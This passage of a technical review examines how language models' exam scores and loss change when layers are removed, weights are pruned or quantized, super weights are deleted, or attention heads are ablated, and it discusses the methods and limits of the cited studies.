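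Newer models kept a significant lead on two of five harder tests. On MMLU-Pro the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest problems in the MATH collection of mathematics problems it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. The format may explain part of the remaining lead too, because MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four, so the models had little practice with the letters after D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The rest of the lead could come from a real improvement in newer models or from practice data that suited these tests poorly.

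The remaining effect depends more on training computation than on the number of parameters. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. Training them took similar amounts of computation because the smaller model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion. Du and colleagues had already found that models of different sizes score about the same when their loss is equal, and in Snell and colleagues' experiments this remained true after fine-tuning.

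## Removing whole layers

Every comparison so far has been between separately trained models. Researchers can also take one finished model that does well on an exam and remove layers until it fails. The reduced copies all come from the same training run, so differences in pretraining data or random seed cannot explain why one scores lower than another.

### Finding a block to cut

Each layer only adds its output to a running sum. Gromov and colleagues therefore reasoned that they could remove a whole block of layers if the sum was nearly the same before and after the block, because the next layer would still get almost the same input.

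They measured the change as an angle. The state of the sum is a long list of numbers, which gives it a direction, like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. For a block of *n* layers that begins at layer ℓ,

distance = (1/π) × arccos[ *x*(ℓ) · *x*(ℓ+*n*) / (‖*x*(ℓ)‖ × ‖*x*(ℓ+*n*)‖) ]

Here *x*(ℓ) is the state that enters the block and *x*(ℓ+*n*) is the state that leaves it. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* as an arrow. The distance is 0 when the two states point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) are about 16 degrees apart, a distance of 0.09. The team used the state at the last token of each passage because only that token has access to the whole passage.

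The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose how many layers to remove.
2. Calculate the distance for every block of that length, averaged over many passages of text.
3. Delete the block with the smallest distance.
4. Feed the state that used to enter the block straight into the layer after it.
5. If necessary, heal the model with a short round of further training on web text.

In most of the seven models they examined, the smallest distances were among the deeper layers, near the output. The last layer was an exception because it changed the state a great deal. This suggested an even simpler method of cutting backwards from the second-to-last layer without measuring anything. Exam scores under this method soon fell close to chance without healing, but with healing it did nearly as well as the method based on angles.

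### Exam scores and loss after pruning

MMLU scores stayed near their original level over a long stretch of pruning and then fell sharply to chance.

| Models | Layers in the full model | Share removed when MMLU fell to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen (7 and 14 billion) | 32 and 40 | 20% |

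Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have less redundancy because developers train them on more text relative to their size, or that deep models have more layers to spare. In the Qwen models, the angle was also small for some blocks near the input, which may be why these models' scores fell so early.

Before healing, the loss on web text jumped at about the point where the MMLU score fell, and reached the level of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. After healing, the loss rose slowly and roughly in a straight line, with no jump where the MMLU score collapsed. In Llama-2-70B, the loss was still rising smoothly with 80% of the layers gone. Healing had only a modest effect on the MMLU score, which fell after a slightly larger share of the layers was removed.

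Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the one in accuracy. One possible reason is that the healing text is web text with very few exam questions, so training on it improves the prediction of ordinary words but hardly ever involves answer letters. OLMo-7B-0424 needed over a thousand times as much training text as healing provides before it scored above chance on questions answered by letter. A healed model could therefore predict web text fairly well and still be unable to connect an answer to its letter. Testing the pruned models in the cloze format, without letters, would help test this. Letters cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, collapsed in the same way. However, BoolQ also requires an answer in a fixed form.

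By contrast, Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K (the school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (the common-sense test) began to fall as soon as the team removed any layers. The team considered whether deep layers are needed for reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. To separate the two explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Scores again stayed fairly flat at first, which favours the first explanation. But the test is weak, because the full model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

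### Does the knowledge sit in the early layers?

Gromov and colleagues infer from these results that the shallow layers, those near the input, are probably critical for storing knowledge, while the deeper layers matter for calculations such as mathematical reasoning. They also consider it possible that current training methods fail to make good use of the deeper layers.

The evidence that shallow layers store facts is indirect. The model can answer MMLU questions without many of its deep layers, but removing shallow layers would not show that they hold the facts, because the whole model depends on them. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested four model families and found a few small groups of layers in each, usually the first ones, whose removal more than doubled perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so doubling it adds 0.69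 to the loss. A model damaged that much might fail MMLU regardless of which layers store the facts.

Deep layers may also be useful in ways that the exam does not measure. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten mathematics problems. Except for the last few, layers in the second half changed the running sum much less than layers in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the model computed for later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

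This could explain why loss and accuracy diverge. Pruning the deep layers can lower the probability of the right letter, which raises the loss, without changing which letter the model picks.

The method used to score MMLU also affects which layers seem to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the options, only the earliest layers were important. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle or deep layers also lowered scores substantially, though some of those drops could have occurred because the scoring program did not recognise the format of the answers. On HellaSwag, removing any single middle or late layer hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it doubtful that the test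 depends on deep layers in every model.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B often lowered the probability of the correct token and the share of right answers. Because the model did not have to write out any reasoning, the damage must have affected arithmetic itself. Removing certain layers also made models leave brackets unclosed in computer code, but affected their summaries of news articles much less.

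These results support the idea that pruning can damage calculation while leaving scores on factual exams largely intact. They do not support a general division between knowledge in shallow layers and reasoning in deep ones. The sensitive layers for arithmetic were near the middle in Llama and deeper in Qwen-2.5-7B. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K also take several steps, and errors accumulate across them, so scores could fall abruptly even if each step became only slightly less reliable.

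### Different goals, different spare layers

The share of layers that a model can lose also depends on how researchers choose them. *ShortGPT* (2024) introduced a widely used score called Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the state:

Block Influence = 1 − cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output

The method averages or sums the score over many tokens, then deletes the lowest-scoring layers together. Because it scores each layer in the intact model, it can miss the effect of removing several at once.

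Su and colleagues measured that effect by trying every combination. They mostly grouped layers into pairs and removed up to six pairs at a time, which gave about 53,000 pruned models. Outside the few critical groups, removing two nearby groups usually raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. When they removed four or more groups without repair, the best choice was always to spread the cuts over two or three places. Removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

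This result reversed when Su and colleagues added a simple repair. They replaced each run of removed layers with a linear map, a fixed set of multiplications and additions fitted to imitate what the run had done. The best choice was then to remove one block, or one block and a second short run. Gromov and colleagues had expected scattered cuts to work worse because every gap creates another mismatch. That is roughly right, but only for models with this repair.

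Whether MMLU scores collapse can depend on which layers are removed. Su and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B and applied the same kind of repair each time. When they chose layers to keep the loss on Wikipedia text low, MMLU scores fell to between 24% and 28%. With ShortGPT's method, which removed deep layers, the models scored 67.1% and 68.4%. MMLU performance depended on middle layers whose removal had little effect on the Wikipedia loss. With 15 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers removed, a search that used MMLU questions to choose the layers kept the score at 53.3%, while no other method they tried scored above 26.7%.

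A model can therefore score well above chance or no better than guessing after losing the same number of layers. The percentages that Gromov and colleagues report depend on the pruning method as well as the model, so they are not fixed limits on how much of the model an exam requires. The importance of the middle layers is also evidence against the idea that the knowledge for MMLU is mainly in the shallow layers, though the model could need the middle layers to choose among the options rather than to store facts.

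In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two goals for choosing which layers to remove from three 8-billion-parameter models, predicting web text well and favouring the right answers to common-sense questions. The first goal led mostly to cuts in a continuous stretch of middle and late layers, and the second to more scattered cuts. When they removed seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B with the simplest search, the model pruned for web text had an average perplexity of 21 and scored 59.3% on six tests. The model pruned for common sense had a much higher perplexity, 166, but scored slightly better, at 62.5%.

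Kim and colleagues changed both the goal and the data, so they cannot tell which caused the difference. They also used only one seed. The search method affected accuracy about as much as the goal did, but it had a much smaller effect on perplexity.

### The layer where the right option takes the lead

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, argue that pruned models fail because they no longer reach a decision, even though much of their internal information survives. To follow a decision as it forms, they calculate a decision margin after every layer:

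decision margin = average over questions of (score of the right option − highest score of a wrong option)

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. If the right option scores 3.0 and the wrong ones score 2.2, 1.0 and 0.5, the margin on that question is 0.8. A model normally computes logits only from its final layer. To get them for an earlier layer, Shi and colleagues use a technique called the logit lens, which passes that layer's state directly through the model's final normalisation and output head, skipping the layers in between.

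Shi and colleagues studied three models, mainly on two science exams and HellaSwag. In most cases the margin was negative in the early layers and became positive rather abruptly. This happened at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They call the layers before this change the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. In the first 13 or so layers of Llama3-8B, the logit lens gave the same option for almost every question. The choices then became more varied until the right option scored highest.

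To see how pruning affects this process, they removed layers greedily. At each step they calculated Block Influence for the remaining layers, deleted the lowest-scoring one, and tested the model again. If accuracy dropped too far in one step, they went back to the full model, removed the same number of layers at once, and continued from there. This avoids some early collapses caused by an unlucky sequence of cuts, but does not guarantee the best set of layers.

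The results for Llama3-8B fit their account well. The first 11 layers removed were 18 to 28, all in the Decisive Phase. The twelfth was layer 17, just before the crossing. With all 12 gone, the model collapsed, and its margin stayed negative through to the output. Shi and colleagues conclude that models can lose much of the Decisive Phase safely but collapse when pruning reaches the Silent Phase.

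They also compared the internal states of full and pruned models using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two sets of states arrange the same inputs. With half of Llama3-8B's layers removed, the averaged hidden states after its last layer were most similar to those after layer 24 of the full model. But at the token where the model gives its answer, the state was most similar to the one after layer 9. The researchers take this to mean that the pruned model still has the knowledge but has not formed a decision.

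The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because two sets of states can arrange questions similarly without containing the detail needed to answer them. For example, Shi and colleagues found that on HellaSwag, the full and pruned versions of Llama2-7B had similar states at the answer token although both performed poorly. The similarity is evidence against a complete loss of internal structure, but it does not show that particular facts remain usable.

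### How far three models can take the argument

Models in which the right option took the lead at a later layer also tolerated less pruning. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between that layer and the share of layers they could remove before collapse. The calculation pools several tasks, but tasks run on the same model are not independent, and there were only three models. The right option took the lead at almost the same layer in the two Llama models, which also tolerated similar amounts of pruning. Three points always lie close to a straight line when two of them nearly coincide, so the strong correlation mostly reflects the difference between the Llama models and Qwen3-4B.

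The details of the cuts do not always match the two phases either. The fourth layer removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, deep inside the Silent Phase, yet the model did not collapse at that point. Removing single layers from Llama3-8B gave a mixed picture too:

| Layer removed | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82.8% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 17 | 72.3% | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| 18 | 81.7% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
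| 19 | 82.7% | 71.9% | 64.7% |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7% | 51.0% | 54.5% |

Layer 17 clearly matters more than its neighbours. But layer 16 is also in the Silent Phase, and removing it did about as little harm on ARC-Challenge and MMLU as removing layer 19. Removing layers 18 and 19 together did far more harm than removing either one alone, although both are on the supposedly safe side of the boundary. Layer 17 may be a bottleneck for these benchmarks, but the results do not show a sharp division between fragile and expendable layers.

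Shi and colleagues also added random noise to the states and found that the margin was much more sensitive to noise added in the Silent Phase. A simpler explanation could be that noise added early passes through more layers, each of which can amplify it. Early layers would then probably look more fragile even if no decision formed at a particular depth.

A layer with a negative average margin can still contain information about the answer. Guessing also gives a negative average margin, because the margin compares the right option with the highest-scoring of several wrong ones. If the margins are spread evenly around their average, an average of zero corresponds to about 50% accuracy. On a four-option exam, a layer with a slightly negative average margin could therefore be far above the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

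The logit lens adds another uncertainty because the output head was trained on states from the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network, and that it works poorly on several models. This kind of bias could make one answer letter dominate in the early layers even if the model itself did not favour it. Shi and colleagues apply the final normalisation to make the layers comparable, but the standard logit lens already includes this step, and it does not translate one layer's representation into another's.

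The tuned lens deals with this by training a small linear translator for each layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used it on four models and also found two stages. On MMLU, the letters A to D rose to the top of the predictions in roughly the first half of the layers, and the models settled on one of them in later layers.

They checked this without a lens by copying the state at the answer position from one run into the same layer of another. The first run was a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and the second was an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late one. This is good evidence that models settle on a set of possible answers partway through their layers. It does not show at which layer the correct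 answer becomes the most likely, so it supports the general idea of stages more than the exact boundaries at layers 18, 19 and 30.

### A cliff without a missing part

A sharp fall in accuracy can occur even if every removed layer does the same small amount of damage. Suppose that each question has a lead, the score of the right option minus that of its best rival, and that the leads follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The model gets a question right when its lead is above zero, so

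accuracy = Φ(average lead / spread)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the leads and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Now suppose that the average lead starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with each layer removed.

| Layers removed | Average lead | Accuracy if the spread is 1 | Accuracy if the spread is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 84% | 100% |
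| 15 | 0.5 | 69% | 98% |
| 18 | 0.2 | 58% | 79% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With a spread of 1, accuracy falls from 98% to 25% as the average lead drops by 2.67, which takes about 27 layers. With a spread of 0.25, the same fall takes a drop of only 0.67, or about seven layers, after a long stretch in which accuracy hardly changes. The formula does not describe a real exam below 25%, because a badly damaged model would still score about that by guessing. Each removal in this example lowers the average lead by the same amount, so a sharp fall in accuracy alone does not show that the last layer removed contained the ability.

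The example also produces both patterns that Gromov and colleagues found. Scores on a test with widely spread leads decline from the start, as they did on HellaSwag, while scores on a test with closely grouped leads hold steady and then drop sharply, as they did on MMLU. In the second case, the pass mark turns a gradual change into a sudden one, as it does with growing models. The difference between the tests could therefore come from how the leads are distributed, even if both tests depend on the same layers.

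Real models are less regular than the example. Shi and colleagues found that the margin at the output fell continually as they removed layers from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B. This is consistent with the example, but the margin may not have fallen by equal amounts, since the single-layer results show that some layers matter much more than others. The example also fits healed models better than unhealed ones, because before healing the loss jumps near the point of collapse, which suggests more general damage. Even if the loss on web text changes smoothly, the leads on exam questions may not shrink smoothly.

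Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of change during the flat stretch. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, they removed the last layers of Llama2-13B and counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. MMLU accuracy barely moved at first, but the number of flips rose almost linearly. If 60 of 1,000 answers become wrong and another 60 become right, the score is unchanged although 12% of the answers have flipped.

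The bell-curve example starts with too few wrong answers to produce many flips in both directions. Suppose instead that a model knows 60% of the answers, guesses the rest, and scores 70%. The first few removals would change which guesses were right, with gains and losses roughly cancelling out, while the leads on the known answers would shrink but stay above zero. In separate tests with compressed weights, Dutta and colleagues found that answers changed most often when the top two options were close, and that wrong answers changed more often than right ones. Recording the lead on every question after each removal would show whether the leads on the known answers shrink together or whether removing one particular layer suddenly pushes many of them below zero.

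## Removing single weights and lowering precision

Removing a layer from a large model deletes hundreds of millions of weights, regardless of what each one does. Researchers can be more selective by setting individual weights anywhere in the network to zero, which leaves every layer, head and neuron in place but with fewer connections. They can also keep every weight but store it less precisely, which is called quantization. Models eventually collapse under both methods, but the point of collapse depends heavily on how researchers choose which weights to remove or how they round them.

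### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It works well if all the inputs to a neuron are about equally strong, because a small weight then has a small effect. In large language models the inputs are very unequal, and a few are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a rule called Wanda that takes both into account:

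score = |weight| × strength of its input

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs over a sample of text. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input has strength 10, while another is 0.5 and its input has strength 1. Their scores are 1.0 and 0.5. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight because it is smaller, while Wanda deletes the second because it contributes half as much to the output.

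When Sun, Liu and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its average score on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. Llama-2-70B fell from 67.1% to 60.9% with magnitude pruning but lost almost nothing with Wanda. The results also depended on which weights were compared with each other. With magnitude pruning, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 17.3 when the researchers deleted the smallest weights in each layer, but 8.9 when they deleted the smallest among the weights that multiply the same input.

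Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, pruned Llama-2-7B by several methods and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. One of the methods, SparseGPT, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. Taking the logarithm of the perplexities gives these losses:

| Weights deleted | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
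|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 8.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 10.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 80% | no valid result | 8.4 | 3.9 |

When magnitude pruning removes 60% of its weights, the model is close to blind guessing (a loss of about 10.4), but it still predicts text fairly well when either of the other two rules removes the same share. As with removing layers, the point of collapse depends on the method as well as the model.

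Smaller choices also affect perplexity. Wanda needs sample text to measure the inputs, and when Ma and colleagues took that text from a different collection, perplexity at 70% sparsity rose from 57 to 256. At 50% sparsity, perplexity rose from 6.3 to 10.5 when they had to delete exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern some chips can process faster.

### Four kinds of compression

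The same team compared about 40 methods on Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models in a 2026 article in npj Artificial Intelligence. According to Berti and colleagues, the team found that performance declines gradually up to a critical point and then collapses.

| Operation | What it does | Reported point of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | Sets single weights to zero | 55–65% removed |
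| Structured pruning | Deletes whole neurons, heads or layers | 30–45% removed |
| Quantization | Stores each weight with fewer bits | Below 3 bits |
| Low-rank approximation | Replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones | 20–30% removed |

The last operation could, for example, replace a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million weights, with a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix multiplied by a 1,024 × 4,096 one. The two smaller matrices have 8.4 million weights in total, but their product can only approximate the original. *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) gives a range of 16–40% for this operation, depending on the strategy.

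The ranges are rough guides at best. In the team's own 2025 experiments, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after structured pruning removed half of the model ranged from 10 to 317, depending on the method and on whether they trained the model further. In those experiments, they put the collapse at about 50%, which is also closer to what Gromov and colleagues found for the Llama-2 models' MMLU scores when removing layers.

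Some of the apparent suddenness comes from measuring damage by perplexity, which grows exponentially with loss. With one structured method and no further training, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose from 5.7 at 10% compression to 20 at 50% and 163 at 80%, while the loss rose more gradually, from 1.7 to 3.0 to 5.1. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Compression Laws for Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 structured-compression experiments on eight models and found that loss rose with the square of the share removed. On such a curve, going from 40% to 50% raises the loss three times as much as going from 10% to 20%, even though there is no threshold.

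With magnitude pruning, by contrast, the collapse is abrupt on the loss scale too. The loss rose by 5.5 between 50% and 60% sparsity, after rising by only about 1 over all the earlier steps.

The 2026 article attributes the collapse points to three separate kinds of redundancy, in the network's structure, the precision of its numbers and its matrices. In this account, each method relies on one kind, and the model collapses when the method has used it up. If the three kinds are separate, combining methods should leave each collapse point about where it was, and Berti and colleagues report that the article found this. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) disputes this for low-rank approximation and quantization. It gives a mathematical proof that the two interfere with each other and reports experiments in which combining them did significant damage.

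### Fewer bits per weight

With *b* bits, a weight can take 2^*b* different values. If those values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the gap between neighbours is

gap = 2 / (2^*b* − 1)

The gap between adjacent values is 0.008 at 8 bits, 0.13 at 4 bits, 0.29 at 3 bits and 0.67 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the only possible values are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, so a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.33. Going from 3 bits to 2 widens the gap by 0.38, about three times as much as going from 8 bits to 4. A graph of performance against bits can therefore show a sharp drop at the low end even if performance declines steadily as the rounding errors grow.

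Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on 67 tool-calling tasks, such as looking up a city's temperature and converting it. The instructions were mostly in Polish. All three models failed abruptly when precision dropped from 3 bits to 2.

| Model | Tasks passed at 3 bits | Tasks passed at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion parameters | 48 | 3 |
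| Bielik-Minitron, 7 billion | 31 | 10 |
| PLLuM, 8 billion | 15 | 1 |

The second model is a pruned and retrained version of the first, so these are closer to two independent cases than three. The models also failed in different ways. At 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter model mostly made up an answer at the first step, while the smaller related model continued for a median of four steps and 9,100 tokens. If one particular ability had disappeared at the threshold, the failures would probably have been more alike.

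The original scoring made the sharp drop in accuracy appear at too high a precision, between 4 and 3 bits. Some correct answers had decimals, such as 7.76, and a model that reasonably rounded an intermediate result failed the exact match. After Prejzner changed the tasks so that rounding made no difference, the drop appeared one step lower.

These collapses occurred even though quantization removes no parameters. An ability can depend on many weights being accurate enough at the same time, and there may be no particular weight or group of weights whose loss explains the failure.

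Exams show a much less regular cliff. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on MMLU at several precisions:

| Parameters | MMLU at 8 bits | MMLU at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 59.8% | 31.5% |
| 3 billion | 66.4% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| 14 billion | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| 32 billion | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| 72 billion | 84.3% | 81.8% |

Larger models generally lost less, which fits the 2026 article's finding that they collapse later. The trend is uneven, though, and the 7-billion-parameter model used a different 2-bit format from the others. A model with half a billion parameters scored about 23% at every precision, which is no better than guessing, so it had no ability that lower precision could remove.

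The 14-billion-parameter model lost only 5 points in the same 2-bit format in which the 11-billion-parameter Bielik completed only 3 of 67 tasks. The models differ, but their tests differ more. Most of the harder tool tasks require several correct calls in a row, and one badly formed step fails the whole task. However, accumulated errors cannot be the main reason for Bielik's low score, because more than half of its failures came at the first step.

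A model file can also use more bits per weight than the number on its label. The 2-bit file for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up 29.8 gigabytes, or about 3.3 bits per weight, because the format keeps some parts at higher precision. On Llama-2-7B, this family of formats gave a perplexity of 5.9 at a nominal 2 bits, while another method, GPTQ, gave 1,784. Berti and colleagues describe earlier tests by Liu and others in which LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters kept most of their abilities at 4 bits but often fell to near-random accuracy at 2. The feed-forward blocks were especially sensitive to rounding, and further training recovered much of the loss.

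### Which abilities fail first

In 2023, Jin and others compared two abilities as they pruned weights: recalling facts from training and using information supplied in the prompt. Fact recall declined significantly once they had removed more than about 30% of the weights, while the ability to use information in the prompt largely remained even after they had removed 60–70%. Fact recall also declined first as models trained from scratch got smaller. This order fits the training runs by Du and colleagues, in which reading comprehension improved before MMLU scores did.

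Removing layers seems to degrade abilities in a different order, since Llama-2-70B's score on MMLU, a largely factual exam, fell later than its mathematics score. The two findings may be compatible, because MMLU only requires a model to recognise facts. But they still make it risky to claim that a damaged model generally loses facts first or last.

Another 2023 study, by Yin and others, found that harder tasks lost performance sooner as more of the smallest weights were deleted, and that further training did not fully repair the damage. They concluded that small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. In their experiments, the effect of quantization did not depend as clearly on difficulty, but a more recent case suggests that it sometimes can. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, an article on a compressed model from the company PrismML, reports that a conventional 2-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter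 model still scored 88.9% on a corrected version of MMLU but only 57.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition. PrismML's own 1-bit version scored at least 87% on AIME. A model can therefore still do hard mathematics at low precision, and the conventional format must be part of the reason the 2-bit version scored so much lower.

The order can also depend on how researchers measure the loss. These are the scores that Ma and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the last column taking 25% as chance:

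| Test | 16 bits | 2 bits | Points lost | Share of the above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90% | 56% | 34 | 52% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77% | 47% | 30 | 58% |
| MMLU | 60.1% | 31.5% | 29 | 81% |

The easiest test lost the most points but the smallest share of its above-chance score. Both calculations are valid, and the differences between the two ARC tests are small compared with the noise. For example, the half-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Easy rose from 45% at 3 bits to 62% at 2 bits, which is very unlikely to be a real improvement.

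### Single weights that a model cannot lose

A few weights matter far more than the rest. Yu and others reported in 2024 that deleting a single weight, out of billions, could destroy a language model's ability to produce text. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and test scores fell to the level of guessing. The team called such weights "super weights" and located them by the extremely large activations they cause when the model runs.

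Size alone does not identify super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. But deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it had no effect on any of three measures, even though the largest in Qwen were bigger than those in the smaller OLMo model. Qwen and Gemma may still have super weights that are not among their largest weights.

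By the usual ablation test, a super weight is necessary for arithmetic, grammar and every exam the model can pass, but it cannot contain these abilities. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so it holds far too little information to record the world's capitals, let alone how to add. It matters because the rest of the network developed during training with that weight's effect always present.

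Because the model rescales the residual stream, one number can affect all the others. Suppose a token's list has 4,096 numbers, one of them 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size, and the model divides them all by their root mean square. With the large number present, the divisor is about 15.7 and the others shrink to about 0.06. Without it, they stay at about 1. Losing the large number therefore makes the others about 16 times larger, and the next component gets an input unlike any in training. Every ability fails together, which strongly suggests that the whole network needs the weight behind the large number in order to work, not that the weight stores the abilities.

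### Random deletion and other controls

Suppose researchers use Wanda to delete 30% of a model's weights, and fact recall falls by 20 points while reading comprehension falls by 5. The deleted weights may have stored facts, or fact recall may be more fragile under any damage. To test which is true, the researchers can delete a random 30% of the weights from the same matrices and repeat this with several random draws. If fact recall again falls four times as far as reading comprehension, Wanda's choice of weights probably doesn't explain the difference.

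Super weights complicate this control. If a model has six of them, deleting half its weights at random has only a 1 in 64 chance of keeping all six, so almost every copy could fail at everything simply because it lost a super weight. Researchers should therefore find these weights first and protect them in every version. Random deletion also tends to do more damage than a careful rule at the same sparsity, so it is also worth comparing the versions at equal loss on ordinary text.

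Even a carefully designed importance score needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Gupta scored the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 Medium by the variety of interpretable features in their activity, and compressed the low-scoring heads more heavily. The resulting model had higher perplexity than one made by compressing all heads equally. Gupta suggests that the model was too small and that perplexity was the wrong test. That is possible, but the experiment gives no evidence that the score identifies the heads that matter.

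The tasks need matching as well, because a test on which the model scores right answers only slightly above wrong ones will fail early whichever weights it relies on. Fair comparisons would use tasks with similar starting scores, the same number of options and answers of similar length, and would record the gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's on each question. Researchers would then need to repeat the comparisons with several pruning rules and with quantization. If fact recall failed first every time, the order of failure would probably reflect something about the model, but if the order changed with the method, it would be better evidence about the methods.

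## Switching off chosen heads and neurons

Pruning and quantization change weights throughout a network, so they reveal little about any one part. To study a single attention head or neuron, researchers replace its output during a run and leave the weights as they are. They then measure how much the model's score for the right answer changes relative to its scores for other answers.

### Three replacement values

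The result of switching off a head or neuron depends on whether the researchers replace its output with zero, its average output or its output on a different text (resample ablation).

Suppose that a head outputs 7 when the right answer is A and 5 when it is B, and that later layers favour A if the number is above 6 and B if it is below. On a question whose answer is A, replacing the head's output with its average, 6, means the later layers favour neither answer. Replacing it with 5, taken from another question, makes them favour B. Setting it to zero acts as an extreme signal for B, because zero is far below 6. If the right answer is B, zeroing the head therefore makes the model more confident in that answer.

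Replacing a head's output with zero tests whether the network can do without everything the head writes, including the part that is the same for every question. Replacing it with its average tests whether the network needs the part that differs between questions. Replacing it with the head's output on another question tests whether the answer changes to match the information the head supplies. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that replacements can put a network into a state that no real text would produce. They advise especially against zero, because it changes the size of the residual stream the most.

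Researchers can also measure a head's importance without removing it. The final state is a sum, so they can calculate how much the head's own term adds to the score of the correct token. This is the head's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in that score when they replace the head's output and recompute all the later layers. A head that only supplies information to other heads can have a large total effect and no direct effect.

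### The heads that pick the letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used both measures to study how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model's 80 layers contain 5,120 attention heads (64 per layer) and 80 feed-forward blocks. The team used six subjects in which the model did particularly well. They studied only how it chooses the letter once it has the answer, not how it retrieves the facts.

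They first calculated every component's direct effect on the right letter, compared with its average effect on all four letters, across 128 questions. 45 components, made up of 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects. They then took pairs of questions with different right answers and ran the model on one question while replacing the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on the other. The model mostly gave the letter that was right for the other question.

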